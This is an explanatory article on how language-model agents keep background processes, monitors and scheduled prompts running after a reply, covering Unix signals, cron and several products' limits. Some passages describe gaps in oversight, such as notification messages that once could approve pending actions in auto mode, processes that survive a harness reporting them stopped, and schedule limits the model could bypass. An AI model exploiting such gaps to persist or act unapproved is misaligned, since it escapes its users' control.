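# Scheduled tasks and long-running processes launched by language-model agents

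## What do "session", "process" and "schedule" mean for a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on a computer by reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. The most familiar kind is the coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, both of which run in a terminal window where a developer types requests in ordinary language. Most of what an agent does finishes before it replies, but some of it continues afterward. An agent can start a web server and leave it running, schedule an instruction for nine the next morning, or keep working after the developer closes the window.

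Whether that work continues, and what will stop it, depends on both the agent's own software and the operating system beneath it. Some of their terms overlap confusingly, and "session" in particular has a different meaning in each.

### The agent's side: model, harness, turn, session

A language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It has no memory between calls and can't carry out actions itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model can express the intent to use a tool, but a harness has to execute it. The harness is the software around the model, and it also decides when to call the model again. Some writers treat the prompts and tool descriptions as a separate layer called "scaffolding", but product makers mostly don't make this distinction. In Anthropic's glossary, for example, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude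 is the model inside it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness puts the request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call, which ends the turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

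Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, resends the whole conversation with every request because the requests are stateless. In his example, the second request contains the five items from the first plus three new ones: the model's reasoning, its tool call and the command's output. Everything sent to the model in one request is its context, and the context window is the maximum size of that context plus the model's output. When a conversation approaches this limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic's glossary, instructions given only in conversation may be lost in this step. A passing mention of a server that the agent started three hours earlier could presumably be lost too, so a server can keep running after the model's record of launching it is gone.

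A session is one continuous conversation between a user and an agent, with its own context and, on a local machine, its own program. The conversation can outlast the program. Claude Code writes the conversation to a transcript file and reads it back when the user resumes, so the user can continue a session after its program has exited. In *Quine* (Ke, 2026), a prototype that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, the model keeps nothing between calls, the host program's memory disappears when it exits, and files remain.

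A session looks finished to the user when the agent's reply arrives, because the reply returns control to them. But a process started by one of the agent's tool calls is separate from the reply and may still be running.

### The operating system's side: processes, groups and signals

A process is a running program. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, each process has a numeric process ID and a record of the parent process that created it. A child inherits copies of its parent's user and group identities, so a server that an agent starts on a developer's laptop normally has the developer's permissions. macOS follows the same Unix standard for the basics described below, but Windows has a different scheme.

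Each process also belongs to a process group and an operating-system session. A process group, or "job", is a set of processes that one signal can reach together. An interactive shell (the program that reads typed commands) creates a new group for each command or pipeline. An operating-system session is a set of process groups whose processes share a controlling terminal, if the session has one. Its leader is the process that created it, typically the shell in a terminal window. At most one group in the session is in the foreground at a time, where it can read the keyboard and where Ctrl-C takes effect; the rest are in the background. Operating-system sessions need not match agent sessions, since one agent session may spread its processes over several operating-system sessions, and a single terminal may host many agent sessions in turn.

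Signals are short notices that one process, or the kernel at the core of the operating system, sends to another. Three matter most here, and the manual for the standard C library of GNU, the free-software project, describes them all:

- SIGTERM is the polite stop. A program can catch it, save its state, delete its temporary files and then exit, and it can also ignore the signal. The `kill` command sends SIGTERM unless told otherwise.
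- SIGKILL is the forced stop. No program can catch, block or ignore it, which also means no program gets to tidy up. GNU recommends it as a last resort.
- SIGHUP, short for "hang-up", reports that the terminal has gone, perhaps because someone closed the window or a network connection dropped. By default it ends the process, though a program can choose otherwise.

When a process exits, its children keep running as "orphaned" processes, and the system gives them a new parent. According to Debian's manual page *_exit.2*, that parent is either init, the first process the system starts (process number 1), or the nearest "subreaper", a process registered to take over orphaned processes. The Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2026) gives systemd, the init program of most Linux distributions, as an example of software that uses a subreaper. An orphaned process on a Linux desktop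 may therefore have a parent other than process 1. Being orphaned does not imply a fault, since some programs orphan themselves on purpose.

### A web server and a closed window

Suppose a terminal window's shell is process 500. The shell leads operating-system session 500, whose controlling terminal is that window. The command `python3 -m http.server 8000 &` starts a small web server as process 620, which waits for requests and answers them until something stops it. The ampersand puts the server in the background, so the shell goes on to its next command without waiting. Someone then closes the window while the server is still running.

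The kernel sends SIGHUP to the session leader, shell 500, but not to the server at this point. What happens to the server depends on how the two processes are related.

Suppose first that the shell was running a script. By default, a shell running a script doesn't put its commands in separate process groups, so the server is in the shell's own group, number 500, which is the terminal's foreground group. SIGHUP ends the shell. When a session leader dies, every process in the terminal's foreground group also gets SIGHUP, according to the Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)* and the POSIX text in *_Exit(3p)*, so the server ends too.

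Ctrl-C would also have ended the server, though indirectly. GNU's *Signals*, a chapter of the Bash manual, notes that background commands ignore the Ctrl-C signal when job control is off, so the key press alone does not stop the server. But if it ends shell 500, the session loses its leader, and the same SIGHUP goes to the foreground group.

If a person types the command at an interactive prompt, the server gets its own background process group, 620, so the SIGHUP that the kernel sends to the foreground group does not reach it. The server still ends, because an interactive Bash that receives SIGHUP sends it to all its jobs before exiting. A user can turn this off for any one job with the `disown` command, and the server then survives when the window closes. Under Bash's usual settings, the server also survives if the person types `exit` instead of closing the window, because the shell exits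 without receiving a SIGHUP to pass on.

The remaining case is a server that someone has properly detached. The system call `setsid()` puts the calling process into a new operating-system session and a new process group, with no controlling terminal. The call fails if the process already leads a group, so the usual method is for the process to create a child and exit, and for the child to call `setsid()`. Init or a subreaper adopts the orphaned child before the window closes. When the window does close, the hangup goes to the leader of session 500, and the server doesn't receive it because it is in a different session. The server keeps answering requests on port 8000 until it exits by itself, somebody sends a signal to it or its group, or the machine shuts down.

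The same questions arise when an agent runs the command, with the harness in place of the person typing. Closing the agent's window stops the server only if the server receives a SIGHUP or the harness has tracked the process and stops it before exiting.

### Daemons and cron

A daemon is a process designed to run in the background without a terminal. Database servers and print services are daemons, and so is cron, the traditional Unix scheduler. *crontab(5)* (Vixie, 2012) describes the file format that cron reads. Each user can keep a table of commands. Every minute, cron checks the entries and runs any command that is due, using the account of the table's owner. The first five fields of an entry set the time. The table below explains each field in Vixie's example, `30 4 1,15 * 5`.

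| Field | Allowed values | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0–59 | 30 |
| Hour | 0–23 | 4 |
| Day of month | 1–31 | 1 and 15 |
| Month | 1–12 | `*` (every month) |
| Day of week | 0–7 (0 and 7 are both Sunday) | 5 (Friday) |

The cron schedule `30 4 1,15 * 5` runs a command at 4:30 a.m. on the 1st and 15th of each month and on every Friday, because when both day fields are restricted, cron runs the job if either matches. Hyphens give ranges, so `1-5` in the last field means weekdays. Slashes give steps, but `*/35` in the minute field runs a job at minutes 0 and 35 of each hour rather than every 35 minutes, because the count restarts each hour. A job set for an hour that daylight saving skips does not run that day, and one set for an hour that occurs twice runs twice.

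A cron entry is a line in a file. It stays in effect as long as the file contains it and the cron daemon is running, even after the shell or window where someone wrote it has closed. Agent products have borrowed cron's five-field notation, but they usually store a prompt for a model with it instead of a command.

### Three kinds of launched work

An agent can leave behind a running process, a stored prompt or a running agent, and each needs different conditions to persist.

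| | Background command | Scheduled task | Background session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains after the reply | A process, such as a server or a long test run | A stored prompt with a time or interval | A harness with its conversation |
| Model calls | None | At least one each time it fires | As many as the work takes |
| What it needs to continue | A machine that is on, and no signal that ends the process | A scheduler and a harness running at the due time, plus access to a model | A running harness, on the user's machine or a provider's, plus access to a model |

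The web server in the example is a background command. It uses no tokens and would keep running if the developer's subscription lapsed or the model provider went offline. The model gets no information about what the command is doing until the harness puts some of its output into the context.

When a scheduled task is not firing, only its scheduler runs, and each firing calls the model afresh. It therefore matters where the scheduler runs. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code version 2.1.299, tasks scheduled within a session fire only while the program is running and idle, whereas scheduled cloud tasks don't need the user's machine.

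A background session keeps the entire agent running without an open terminal or window. It can keep launching new work, including background commands and scheduled tasks, so it is the hardest of the three to bound in advance.

When a user resumes a Claude Code session, the program restores the unexpired fixed-interval tasks but does not restart the background commands that were running when the session ended. Ke's layers explain this difference, because a prompt is text that a file can hold, while a process exists only as long as it runs. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents with operating systems mechanism by mechanism, describes resume as restoring "text, not state".

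Li and colleagues also found, in tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), that the identifier a harness assigned to a background task referred to a wrapper around the process, not the process itself. The harness could report the task as stopped while the process kept running. They ran these tests without the interactive interface and on particular versions, so the result may not hold for every release.

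## How do coding agents run commands and servers in the background?

A harness normally waits for a shell command to exit before it queries the model again. This works for a command that lists files or runs a short test, but a web server never exits by itself, so the harness would wait forever. A half-hour test suite would delay everything else in the turn. Coding agents therefore offer a background mode, in which the harness starts the command and immediately queries the model again.

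### A background command in Claude Code

Claude Code lets an ordinary command run for two minutes by default. The model can request up to ten minutes when it makes the call, and users can change both limits with environment variables. According to Anthropic, Claude Code moves a command that reaches its limit to the background, or stops it if it begins with `sleep`.

The model can also start a command in the background from the outset. Suppose a developer asks for a small web page and wants to know whether it loads. The model writes the page, then calls the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, with `python3 -m http.server 8000` and the option `run_in_background` set to true. The harness applies its usual permission rules for Bash calls, starts the server, and immediately returns a task ID to the model. It writes the server's output to a file. The model can then test the page by requesting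 it with `curl`, a command-line download tool. The server keeps running after the model replies and the turn ends.

Machina, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, advises against adding an ampersand to a background command because the harness already runs the command in the background. With an ampersand, the shell could exit at once and leave the server running, and a harness that tracked only the shell would mark the task as finished.

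Users can also put a command in the background by asking for it or by pressing Ctrl+B while the command runs. Pressing Ctrl+Enter to send a queued message also moves a running command to the background, so the model can read the message without waiting. According to Anthropic, since November 4, 2026, a subagent (a helper agent with its own context) working in the background moves any shell command to the background after three minutes. This is meant to limit costs, because the provider keeps a temporary copy of context it has already processed, and that copy could expire while the harness waited for the command.

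Sending output to a file keeps a server's log out of the model's context. The model can read all or part of the file with its Read tool when it needs to. Claude Code ends the command if the output reaches 5 GB.

When a background command exits, the harness notifies the model, so the model doesn't have to keep checking. The user didn't type this notice, so the harness has to keep such messages distinct from the user's own. Anthropic's release notes describe a bug in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other web services) as keyboard input, so they could approve a pending action in auto mode, where a classifier decides most permission requests in the user's place. Claude Code now classes them as task notifications, which can't approve anything.

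A command that hangs does not exit, so it triggers no completion notice. The model can check the output file, but a file that has stopped growing doesn't prove that the command has hung, since a healthy server with no visitors may also print nothing. In unattended sessions, a time limit eventually ends the wait. The table gives the default limits for Claude Code version 2.1.288 and later.

| Command | Time limit |
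|---|---|
| Foreground | 2 minutes, or up to 10 if the model asks |
| Background, in a local session that a person works in | None |
| Background, in an unattended session | 30 minutes, or up to 2 hours if the model asks |
| Background, in a `-p` run with a text prompt | 10 minutes, or up to 2 hours if the model asks |

A `-p` run takes a prompt from the command line, prints the result and exits, which makes it common in scripts and automated tests. But it stays open while a background command from the main conversation is still running, so a forgotten web server can delay the end of an automated test job by ten minutes or more. `-p` runs have the shorter default partly because of this waiting.

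The time limit starts counting when the command enters the background. When time runs out, the harness stops the command and tells the model why. The model can then restart the command with a longer timeout, so the limit doesn't cap the work as a whole. When Anthropic introduced the limit in version 2.1.285, it also covered local sessions, so a developer's server could run for at most two hours under default settings. Version 2.1.288 removed the limit for local sessions.

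### Watching a running process with Monitor

A completion notice is little help with a server, because the events that matter happen while the server runs. The model could check the log every thirty seconds in a loop of `sleep` commands, but the turn couldn't end while the loop ran. In its week 15 notes, Anthropic (2026) presented the Monitor tool as a way to avoid such loops.

With Monitor, the model writes a small script, and the harness runs it in the background and sends each line of output to the model as a message. If the server writes its log to `server.log`, the script could be `tail -f server.log | grep --line-buffered ERROR`, which follows the file as it grows and passes on only the lines that contain "ERROR", each as soon as it appears. The developer can keep working in the same session, and the model responds when a line arrives.

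A watch triggers no model calls while its script prints nothing. jc-aiwiki (2026), a personal wiki that describes the tool, treats silence as "nothing to report", which is correct only if the script detects every kind of failure. If the server hangs without writing an error, the script above prints nothing, just as it would for a healthy server. A better script would also request a page every minute and print a line when no answer comes. However, a script that prints every line of a busy log would trigger model responses again and again.

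Each watch has a deadline of five minutes by default and thirty at most, or ten at most in a `-p` run with a single prompt. When a watch reaches its deadline, it ends, and the model gets one notice and can start it again. Watching a two-hour build therefore takes at least four watches, and monitoring stops if the model fails to renew one. The limits were looser in May 2026, when, according to jc-aiwiki, a watch could last an hour, or as long as the session if the model marked it as persistent.

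Instead of running a script, Monitor can also open a WebSocket, a connection over which a server sends messages as events occur. Each text message becomes one event. The watch ends if a message is larger than 1 MiB or the server closes the connection.

Claude Code applies the user's Bash permission rules to monitor scripts because they are shell commands. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists both Bash and Monitor as requiring permission. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any rule that allows all Monitor scripts, so the classifier reviews each one. Claude Code refuses WebSocket connections to private network addresses and has a separate approval prompt for WebSockets. Until a release of November 6, 2026, some settings could skip that prompt even if the user had a rule to ask about every Bash command. Monitor is not available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft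 Foundry, or when the user has turned telemetry off.

### Codex CLI and Docker's agent

OpenAI's Codex CLI runs background commands in a pseudo-terminal, a software stand-in for a terminal window, so programs that expect a person at a keyboard, such as a debugger or a Python prompt, can run normally. The early design appears in *Unified execution (#3288)*, a code change preserved in a fork (an independent copy) of Codex. The model received a `session_id` that let it return to the same running process, so "session" meant one terminal process, not a conversation. The tool returned at most 128 KiB of output and capped timeouts at 60 seconds.

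At first, interrupting the agent's turn also ended its background shells. *Agent IDE*, a Codex fork, records a later change that made ending them a separate command, and describes the old behavior as surprising for people running local servers or file watchers. By March 2026, background terminals survived an interrupted turn, according to *Background Terminal* (Vaughan, 2026). The feature was still experimental for the public, though OpenAI had it on by default internally. Vaughan describes running a ten-minute test suite in the background while Codex works on the next task, then using `/ps` to check whether the tests passed. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, written when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, still lists `unified_exec` as a feature users can switch on.

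Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes an agent with one set of tools for short commands and another for background jobs. Starting a job immediately returns a job ID, and the harness keeps up to 10 MB of the job's combined output and error messages. Other tools list jobs, show a job's output, stop a job or wait for it to finish. The waiting tool times out after 60 seconds by default, returning the output so far and leaving the job running.

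By default, the model must ask whether a Docker job has finished. If the developer turns on the `recall` option, the model can request a message containing the output when the job ends. Docker recommends `recall` for builds and tests but advises against it for servers. Claude Code's completion notices are also of little use with servers, which normally keep running. Docker's page describes no counterpart to Monitor, so the model has to fetch a server's buffered output itself.

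Before running a background command, Docker's agent also classifies it as safe, destructive or unknown, as it does with ordinary commands. It then runs the command, asks the user or refuses, depending on the session's safety mode. Most long-running commands, such as `npm run dev`, count as unknown, so the agent asks the user about them in the stricter modes. If the user chooses "always allow" for a background `npm` command, the permission covers every background command that starts with `npm`, but no ordinary shell commands. Claude Code needs no separate permission to run a command in the background, because background mode is an option on its Bash tool.

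### When background commands should stop

Both Claude Code and Docker's agent stop background commands when the session ends. Docker's agent also ends the child processes of any job it stops. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code also stops processes that have detached from the task's shell, for example with `setsid`. The hangup signal from a closed terminal window would not reach such a process. A harness killed with SIGKILL cannot run this clean-up.

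A command can also end earlier, depending on which agent started it. If a subagent runs in the foreground, meaning the main agent waits for its result, its background commands stop when it finishes, fails or is interrupted. The main agent should therefore start any server it will need later.

Anthropic's release notes announced that Claude Code would end idle background shell commands under memory pressure, unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_SHELL_PRESSURE_REAP=1`. The change came in version 2.1.193, which was out by June 26, 2026, the date of Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.192 to v2.1.193 Major Updates* (2026). According to Anthropic's later guide to interactive use, the operating system must report critical memory pressure, the session must have been idle for at least thirty minutes, and no turn or subagent may be running. The idle test applies to the session, not the server,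 so a developer who spends forty minutes clicking through a site in a browser without typing anything to the agent could lose the server behind it.

Users on Linux can also set a memory cap that all of a session's commands share. If the commands exceed it, the kernel kills one of them, and the command's result doesn't mention the cap. The model may then look for a bug in the build even though the cap caused the failure.

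Claude Code does not restart background commands when a session is resumed, so it adds a note to the conversation that they didn't finish. According to Anthropic, the model receives this note along with the user's next prompt. The note doesn't trigger a turn by itself, so a developer who resumes a session and opens the site straight away will find the server isn't running. Leaving the commands stopped is reasonable because running one again can repeat its effects. Rerunning a database migration, for instance, might fail halfway or change the data twice.

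### Moving the whole session to the background

A background command needs its session to stay open, and closing the terminal window ordinarily ends a Claude Code session. A background session keeps running after the window closes. The user can move the current conversation into a background session with `/bg` or by pressing the left arrow key on an empty prompt. `claude --bg` followed by a prompt starts a new background session, and `/fork` copies the current conversation into one while the original continues. Users manage these sessions in agent view, a screen that Anthropic labels a research preview, so details may change.

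A service called the supervisor runs the sessions, and Claude Code starts it when it is first needed. Each session has its own process, which keeps running while the agent is working, waiting for permission, or has a scheduled task pending. If the agent has finished or is waiting for the user's next message, and no terminal has been attached for about an hour, the supervisor ends the process to free memory. The conversation stays on disk and continues when the user replies.

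A server that the agent starts in the background from the main conversation keeps running after the agent's process ends, because background commands carry over to the session's next process. Deleting the session stops the server. Users can also set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF` to 1 to make background commands end with the process. The table compares background commands and monitors.

| Event | Background command | Monitor |
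|---|---|---|
| The user exits an ordinary session | Stops | Stops |
| The user moves the session to the background | Keeps running | Stops, after a warning |
| The supervisor ends or restarts the session's process | Keeps running if the main agent started it | Stops |
| The user resumes a session that has ended | Does not restart | Does not restart |

Subagents already running in the background move with the session, unless they own something that can't move, such as a monitor. Scheduled prompts created with `/loop` also move. A workflow, a larger job that coordinates several subagents, continues only if the model launches it again. Any unfinished subagents then start over and use more tokens to repeat their work.

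If the user presses the left arrow key to move a session to the background while a foreground command is running, Claude Code waits about ten seconds for the command to finish and then usually stops it. The background session has no record that the command started, so the model may run it again. Pressing Ctrl+B during the wait avoids this by turning the command into a background command, which moves with the session.

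The session keeps its permission mode, so one that could edit files without asking can still do so after the window closes. It also keeps editing the files it was already working on. By contrast, a session started with `claude --bg` in a Git repository normally creates a Git worktree, a separate working copy, before editing anything, so that parallel sessions don't overwrite each other's changes.

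The supervisor can also run a plain shell command with `claude --bg --exec`. This doesn't use a model, and the output stays in memory until about five minutes after the command exits. If the supervisor stops on macOS or Linux, sessions end after about a minute unless a new supervisor connects. Background sessions survive sleep, but shutting down the machine stops them. After a restart, the user can continue a session from its saved conversation, but Claude Code never reruns a shell job.

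## How do assistants schedule work for later?

A background session can keep an agent's program running all night, but the model runs only when something calls it. A scheduled task calls the model, and a user can create one with a sentence such as "check the build every ten minutes".

OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT as a beta feature in January 2025. Google followed with "scheduled actions" in its Gemini app and rolled the feature out widely on July 1, 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025). Typical uses were reminders and daily summaries. Coding agents got schedulers in the spring of 2026. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its version on March 5 with the changelog entry *Automations*. A scheduled coding agent can change files and open pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) while its owner is asleep,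 so limits on schedules matter more for it than for reminders.

### From a sentence to a stored prompt

In Claude Code, the model turns the sentence into a schedule by calling a tool named `CronCreate`. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the tool takes a five-field cron expression, the prompt to run, and a setting for whether the task repeats. For the build check, the expression would be `*/10 * * * *` and the prompt something like "check whether the build has finished and tell me the result". The harness stores the task under an eight-character ID. Since version 2.1.299, the terminal also shows the time of the next run.

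Typing `/loop 10m check the build` has the same effect. The interval can be in seconds, minutes, hours or days, but cron works in whole minutes, so Claude Code rounds seconds up. Cron also restarts its count every hour, as with the `*/35` example earlier, so it has no simple way to express an interval of 7 or 90 minutes. For these intervals, the model picks the nearest one that works and tells the user which it chose.

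A request such as "remind me at 3pm to push the release branch" creates a task that fires once and then deletes itself. It has to do this because a cron expression has no field for the year, so a reminder for March 15 would otherwise fire again every March.

A scheduled prompt can also call a skill (a saved set of instructions). For example, `/loop 20m /review-pr 1234` repeats a code review every twenty minutes. A scheduled prompt can't run Claude Code's own control commands, such as `/permissions` or `/model`, which the model receives as plain text.

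### What happens when the task fires

Claude Code's scheduler looks for due tasks every second. A due prompt waits in a low-priority queue until the current turn ends, so it can't interrupt the model halfway through an edit. Once the session is idle, the harness runs the stored prompt as an ordinary turn in the same conversation. Each run adds text to the conversation and uses tokens, even if it finds nothing new.

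Claude Code doesn't queue missed runs. If a large refactoring keeps the model busy from 10:05 to 10:50, the build check comes due several times, but Claude Code runs it only once, when the session becomes idle. Otherwise the model would perform the same check four or five times in a row, with the same result.

Claude Code also shifts the times deliberately, a practice called jitter. Many people choose round times, and if every session's tasks ran exactly on schedule, a great many of them would call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. Anthropic gives these rules in its documentation of November 2026:

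- A recurring task runs late by up to half the gap between runs, and by 30 minutes at most. If the gaps are equal, the delay is the same every time. The ten-minute build check can therefore run up to five minutes late, and with a delay of four minutes it would run at 10:04, 10:14 and so on.
- A task that runs every five minutes has no delay. The provider's temporary copy of the context can expire after five minutes, so Claude Code starts each of these runs 15 seconds sooner and can still use the copy.
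- A one-time task set for the hour or half hour runs up to 90 seconds early. At any other minute it runs on time.

A daily task set for 9:00 may start at 9:30. Moving it to 9:03 doesn't help, because the delay still applies, but moving a one-time reminder from 9:00 to 9:03 does avoid the shift.

### Loops in which the model picks the delay

If the user leaves out the interval, as in `/loop check the build`, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each run and prints its choice with a reason. It might wait two minutes for a build that is nearly done and much longer when nothing is pending. Where the Monitor tool is available, the model may also use it to let the build's output start the next turn.

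A fixed-interval loop keeps running until somebody cancels it or it expires. A self-paced loop continues only if the model asks for another run with the `ScheduleWakeup` tool, which it can also use to end the loop when the work is finished. If a run does neither, the harness schedules one fallback run about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends unless that run asks for another. A model that loses track of a self-paced loop will therefore end it by accident, which is safer than accidentally leaving it running, but a model that always finds a reason to look again will keep it going until it expires.

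A user who types only `/loop` gets a built-in maintenance prompt. The model continues unfinished work from the conversation, deals with review comments and failed tests on the current pull request, and looks for bugs if nothing else is pending. The prompt excludes new projects and allows irreversible actions, such as pushing code, only when they continue something already authorized in the conversation.

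Users can replace the built-in prompt with a file called `loop.md`, in the project or in their home folder. Claude Code applies any change to the file at the next run, so a person can correct a loop without restarting it, but anyone who can edit the file can also change what the loop does. Anthropic's sample file includes an instruction to push a small fix to a release branch whenever the automated tests fail, so a custom prompt can contain broader standing instructions than the built-in one.

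### How long a session's tasks last

A Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks. A recurring task expires seven days after its creation, when it runs one last time and deletes itself. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. The limit was originally three days, according to vibecodehq, a website on AI-assisted coding that dated Claude Code's scheduling to early March 2026. A check scheduled every ten minutes would, without interruption, run 432 times in three days and 1,008 times in seven.

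The seven-day limit applies to each task, and a user who needs more time can cancel the task and create it again. Time while the session is closed also counts toward the limit, so a loop scheduled on Monday won't be restored if the user resumes the session eight days later.

Resuming a session restores one-time tasks that are not yet due, along with the unexpired fixed-interval tasks mentioned earlier. Restored tasks don't make up for missed runs. Self-paced loops are not restored, so the user has to start them again. Restoration is fairly new. In April 2026, Anthropic still described `/loop` tasks as not persisting across restarts, but according to the October documentation, they return when the session is resumed.

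A self-paced loop in a background session also stops if its next run comes due while the session's process is down, for example after a crash. The transcript shows a notice once the process starts again, and the user can reply to continue the loop.

Some installations can keep a task across sessions. When Claude Code isn't fetching feature settings from Anthropic, it saves such a task in the project's `.claude/scheduled_tasks.json` file. The task runs only in the folder where the user created it, so if someone copies the project, sessions in the new folder list the task but don't run it.

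### Claude's desktop and cloud tasks

A `/loop` task needs an open session or a background session. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, can schedule what Anthropic calls local tasks, which need neither. The app checks the schedule every minute and starts a new session for each run within a few minutes of the chosen time, provided the app is open and the computer is awake. The new session can read and change local files, but it doesn't include the earlier conversation, so the prompt has to explain the whole job. By default, each run works directly in the user's folder, including on uncommitted changes, but users can choose a separate Git worktree for each run instead.

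When the app starts or the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days for missed runs of Desktop tasks. It runs the most recent missed occurrence of each task and discards the older ones. A daily task that missed six days therefore runs once, and a review scheduled for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. Anthropic suggests putting a condition in the prompt, for example that the model should skip the review after 5 p.m. and report what it missed. The scheduler has no such rule, so this relies on the model to check the time and follow the condition.

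The app's scheduling form rejects any schedule that runs more than once an hour. But a user can ask Claude in conversation to run the tests every half hour, because schedules set that way can run as often as once a minute. The hourly limit is therefore a weak guard against runaway costs, since it restricts the person filling in the form but not the model, which could misread a request and choose too short an interval.

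Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers, or on an organization's own, and don't need the user's computer. Anthropic relaunched its web-based scheduled tasks as "routines" on April 14, 2026, according to the blog post *Claude Code Routines*, and Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* told users that their existing `/schedule` tasks were now routines. By November 2026 the documentation called them scheduled tasks again, although the web address and some menus still used "routines".

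Each cloud run makes a fresh copy of the chosen repositories and opens a new session. The shortest interval between scheduled runs is one hour, and Anthropic also caps the number of runs that can start in an hour. A run can be started by a schedule, an event on GitHub (the code-hosting site), or a web request from another program. These tasks do not expire after seven days. A one-off task turns off after it runs, but a recurring one continues until someone pauses or deletes it, or until it loses something it depends on. If the GitHub connection lapses, for example, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off.

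Time zones also work differently in cloud tasks. In `/loop` and Desktop tasks, `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 a.m. on weekdays in the user's local time. A cloud task with the same five fields runs at 9 a.m. UTC, which is 4 or 5 a.m. in New York, unless the expression names another time zone. The preset schedules convert the time automatically, so this affects only people who write their own cron expressions.

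Anthropic has also moved scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, its agent for general computer work, to the cloud, so they continue while the user's computer is asleep. On individual plans, tasks that users created before October 6 to run on their own computers still run there. If the user picks a local folder for a task, Cowork turns on a "Require this computer" option, and the task runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open.

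### ChatGPT and Codex

In ChatGPT, users usually run a task once, correct the result, and then ask for it again at a set time in the same chat. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends this order and gives the example of a weekday briefing based on a calendar and an inbox. Tasks that need only online services can run in the cloud, but those that need local files require the computer to be on and the desktop app to be running. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has listed tasks on a page called Scheduled.

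The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists limits of 3 active tasks on the Free and Go plans, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. Qualifying paid plans can run a task as often as once an hour. Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, and only in a broad window such as the morning. Users who reach their limit must pause or delete a task, or wait for one to finish, before adding another.

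Tasks can also respond to events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub on most paid plans. These runs have a separate limit of 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks, and OpenAI may group several events together. Users don't control how often these events happen, so without the limit a busy Slack channel could start hundreds of runs in an afternoon.

A recurring ChatGPT task can have an end date or be set to "Never end". OpenAI says inactive tasks may pause automatically but does not say after how long. A monitoring task, which notifies the user when it finds a change, can stop once it meets a condition the user has defined. Until then, its runs can count against the user's allowance even when they post nothing, so a forgotten task can keep using the allowance while it looks idle.

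Some scheduled tasks start without a user request. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a "Weekly finances update" task, which the user can pause or delete like any other. OpenAI's help page has an entry on where the task comes from.

OpenAI's Codex has its own scheduler, called automations. An automation either starts a fresh run each time or returns to an existing conversation. jxnl.co's *two kinds of scheduled work in codex* (2026) recommends choosing based on whether the next run needs the conversation's context. A nightly check for outdated software packages can start fresh, but a follow-up on a half-finished discussion needs the earlier conversation. The post suggests a prompt that also asks the user when the automation should stop.

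OpenAI's *Automations* requires the app to be running and the project to be on disk for project automations. Codex puts any findings in an inbox and archives runs with nothing to report. This spares the user empty reports, but a check that silently stopped working could look much the same as one that found nothing. *Thread Automations vs Claude Code Routines* (2026), an April comparison, found that automations that return to a conversation could run as often as every minute, while Claude's cloud routines could run at most once an hour.

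### Gemini and Cursor

When Google introduced scheduled actions, 9to5Google reported that users could have up to ten active at a time and that each would run within an hour of the chosen time. Gemini Spark, a newer agent for subscribers to Google's most expensive plan, allowed each user up to 50 active schedules in July 2026, with intervals from an hour to a year, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. Spark can also start work when an email matches a filter or when news breaks on a chosen topic.

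At most 15 Spark tasks can run at once. If 15 are already running when a scheduled task comes due, that task doesn't run. Google also warns against using Spark for anything urgent, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

Deleting a conversation in Spark also deletes the schedules created in it, while deleting a chat in ChatGPT only pauses its task. Both products treat the deletion as a sign that the user no longer wants the work, but Spark's users could lose a schedule they meant to keep.

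Cursor's automations start on a schedule or in response to events in services such as GitHub and Slack. Each run gets its own isolated environment in the cloud, but a memory tool lets the agent leave notes for the next run. A mistaken note could therefore affect every later run until someone corrects it.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat and cron jobs

OpenClaw is an agent that exchanges messages with its user through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously. At regular intervals, called heartbeats, the model takes a turn in the agent's main session, with access to the conversation so far. According to OpenClaw, the default interval in April 2026 was 30 minutes, or one hour if the user signed in through Anthropic. Its documentation gave the same defaults in July.

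The standard prompt tells the model to read a checklist called `HEARTBEAT.md` and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model replies `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and the Gateway removes the marker and drops the rest of the reply if it is 300 characters or shorter. The user sees only the alerts. By default the Gateway doesn't send these anywhere, so the user must first choose a destination.

The Gateway skips a heartbeat in several situations:

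- If the main session is busy, it tries again later.
- If the user has set active hours, it waits for the next heartbeat inside them.
- If the checklist exists but is empty, it makes no model call. If the file is missing altogether, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

The checklist is an ordinary file that the agent can rewrite if the user asks. The user can also add an instruction that lets the agent update the list whenever it becomes out of date. The interval then stays fixed, but the agent decides what it will do at each future heartbeat.

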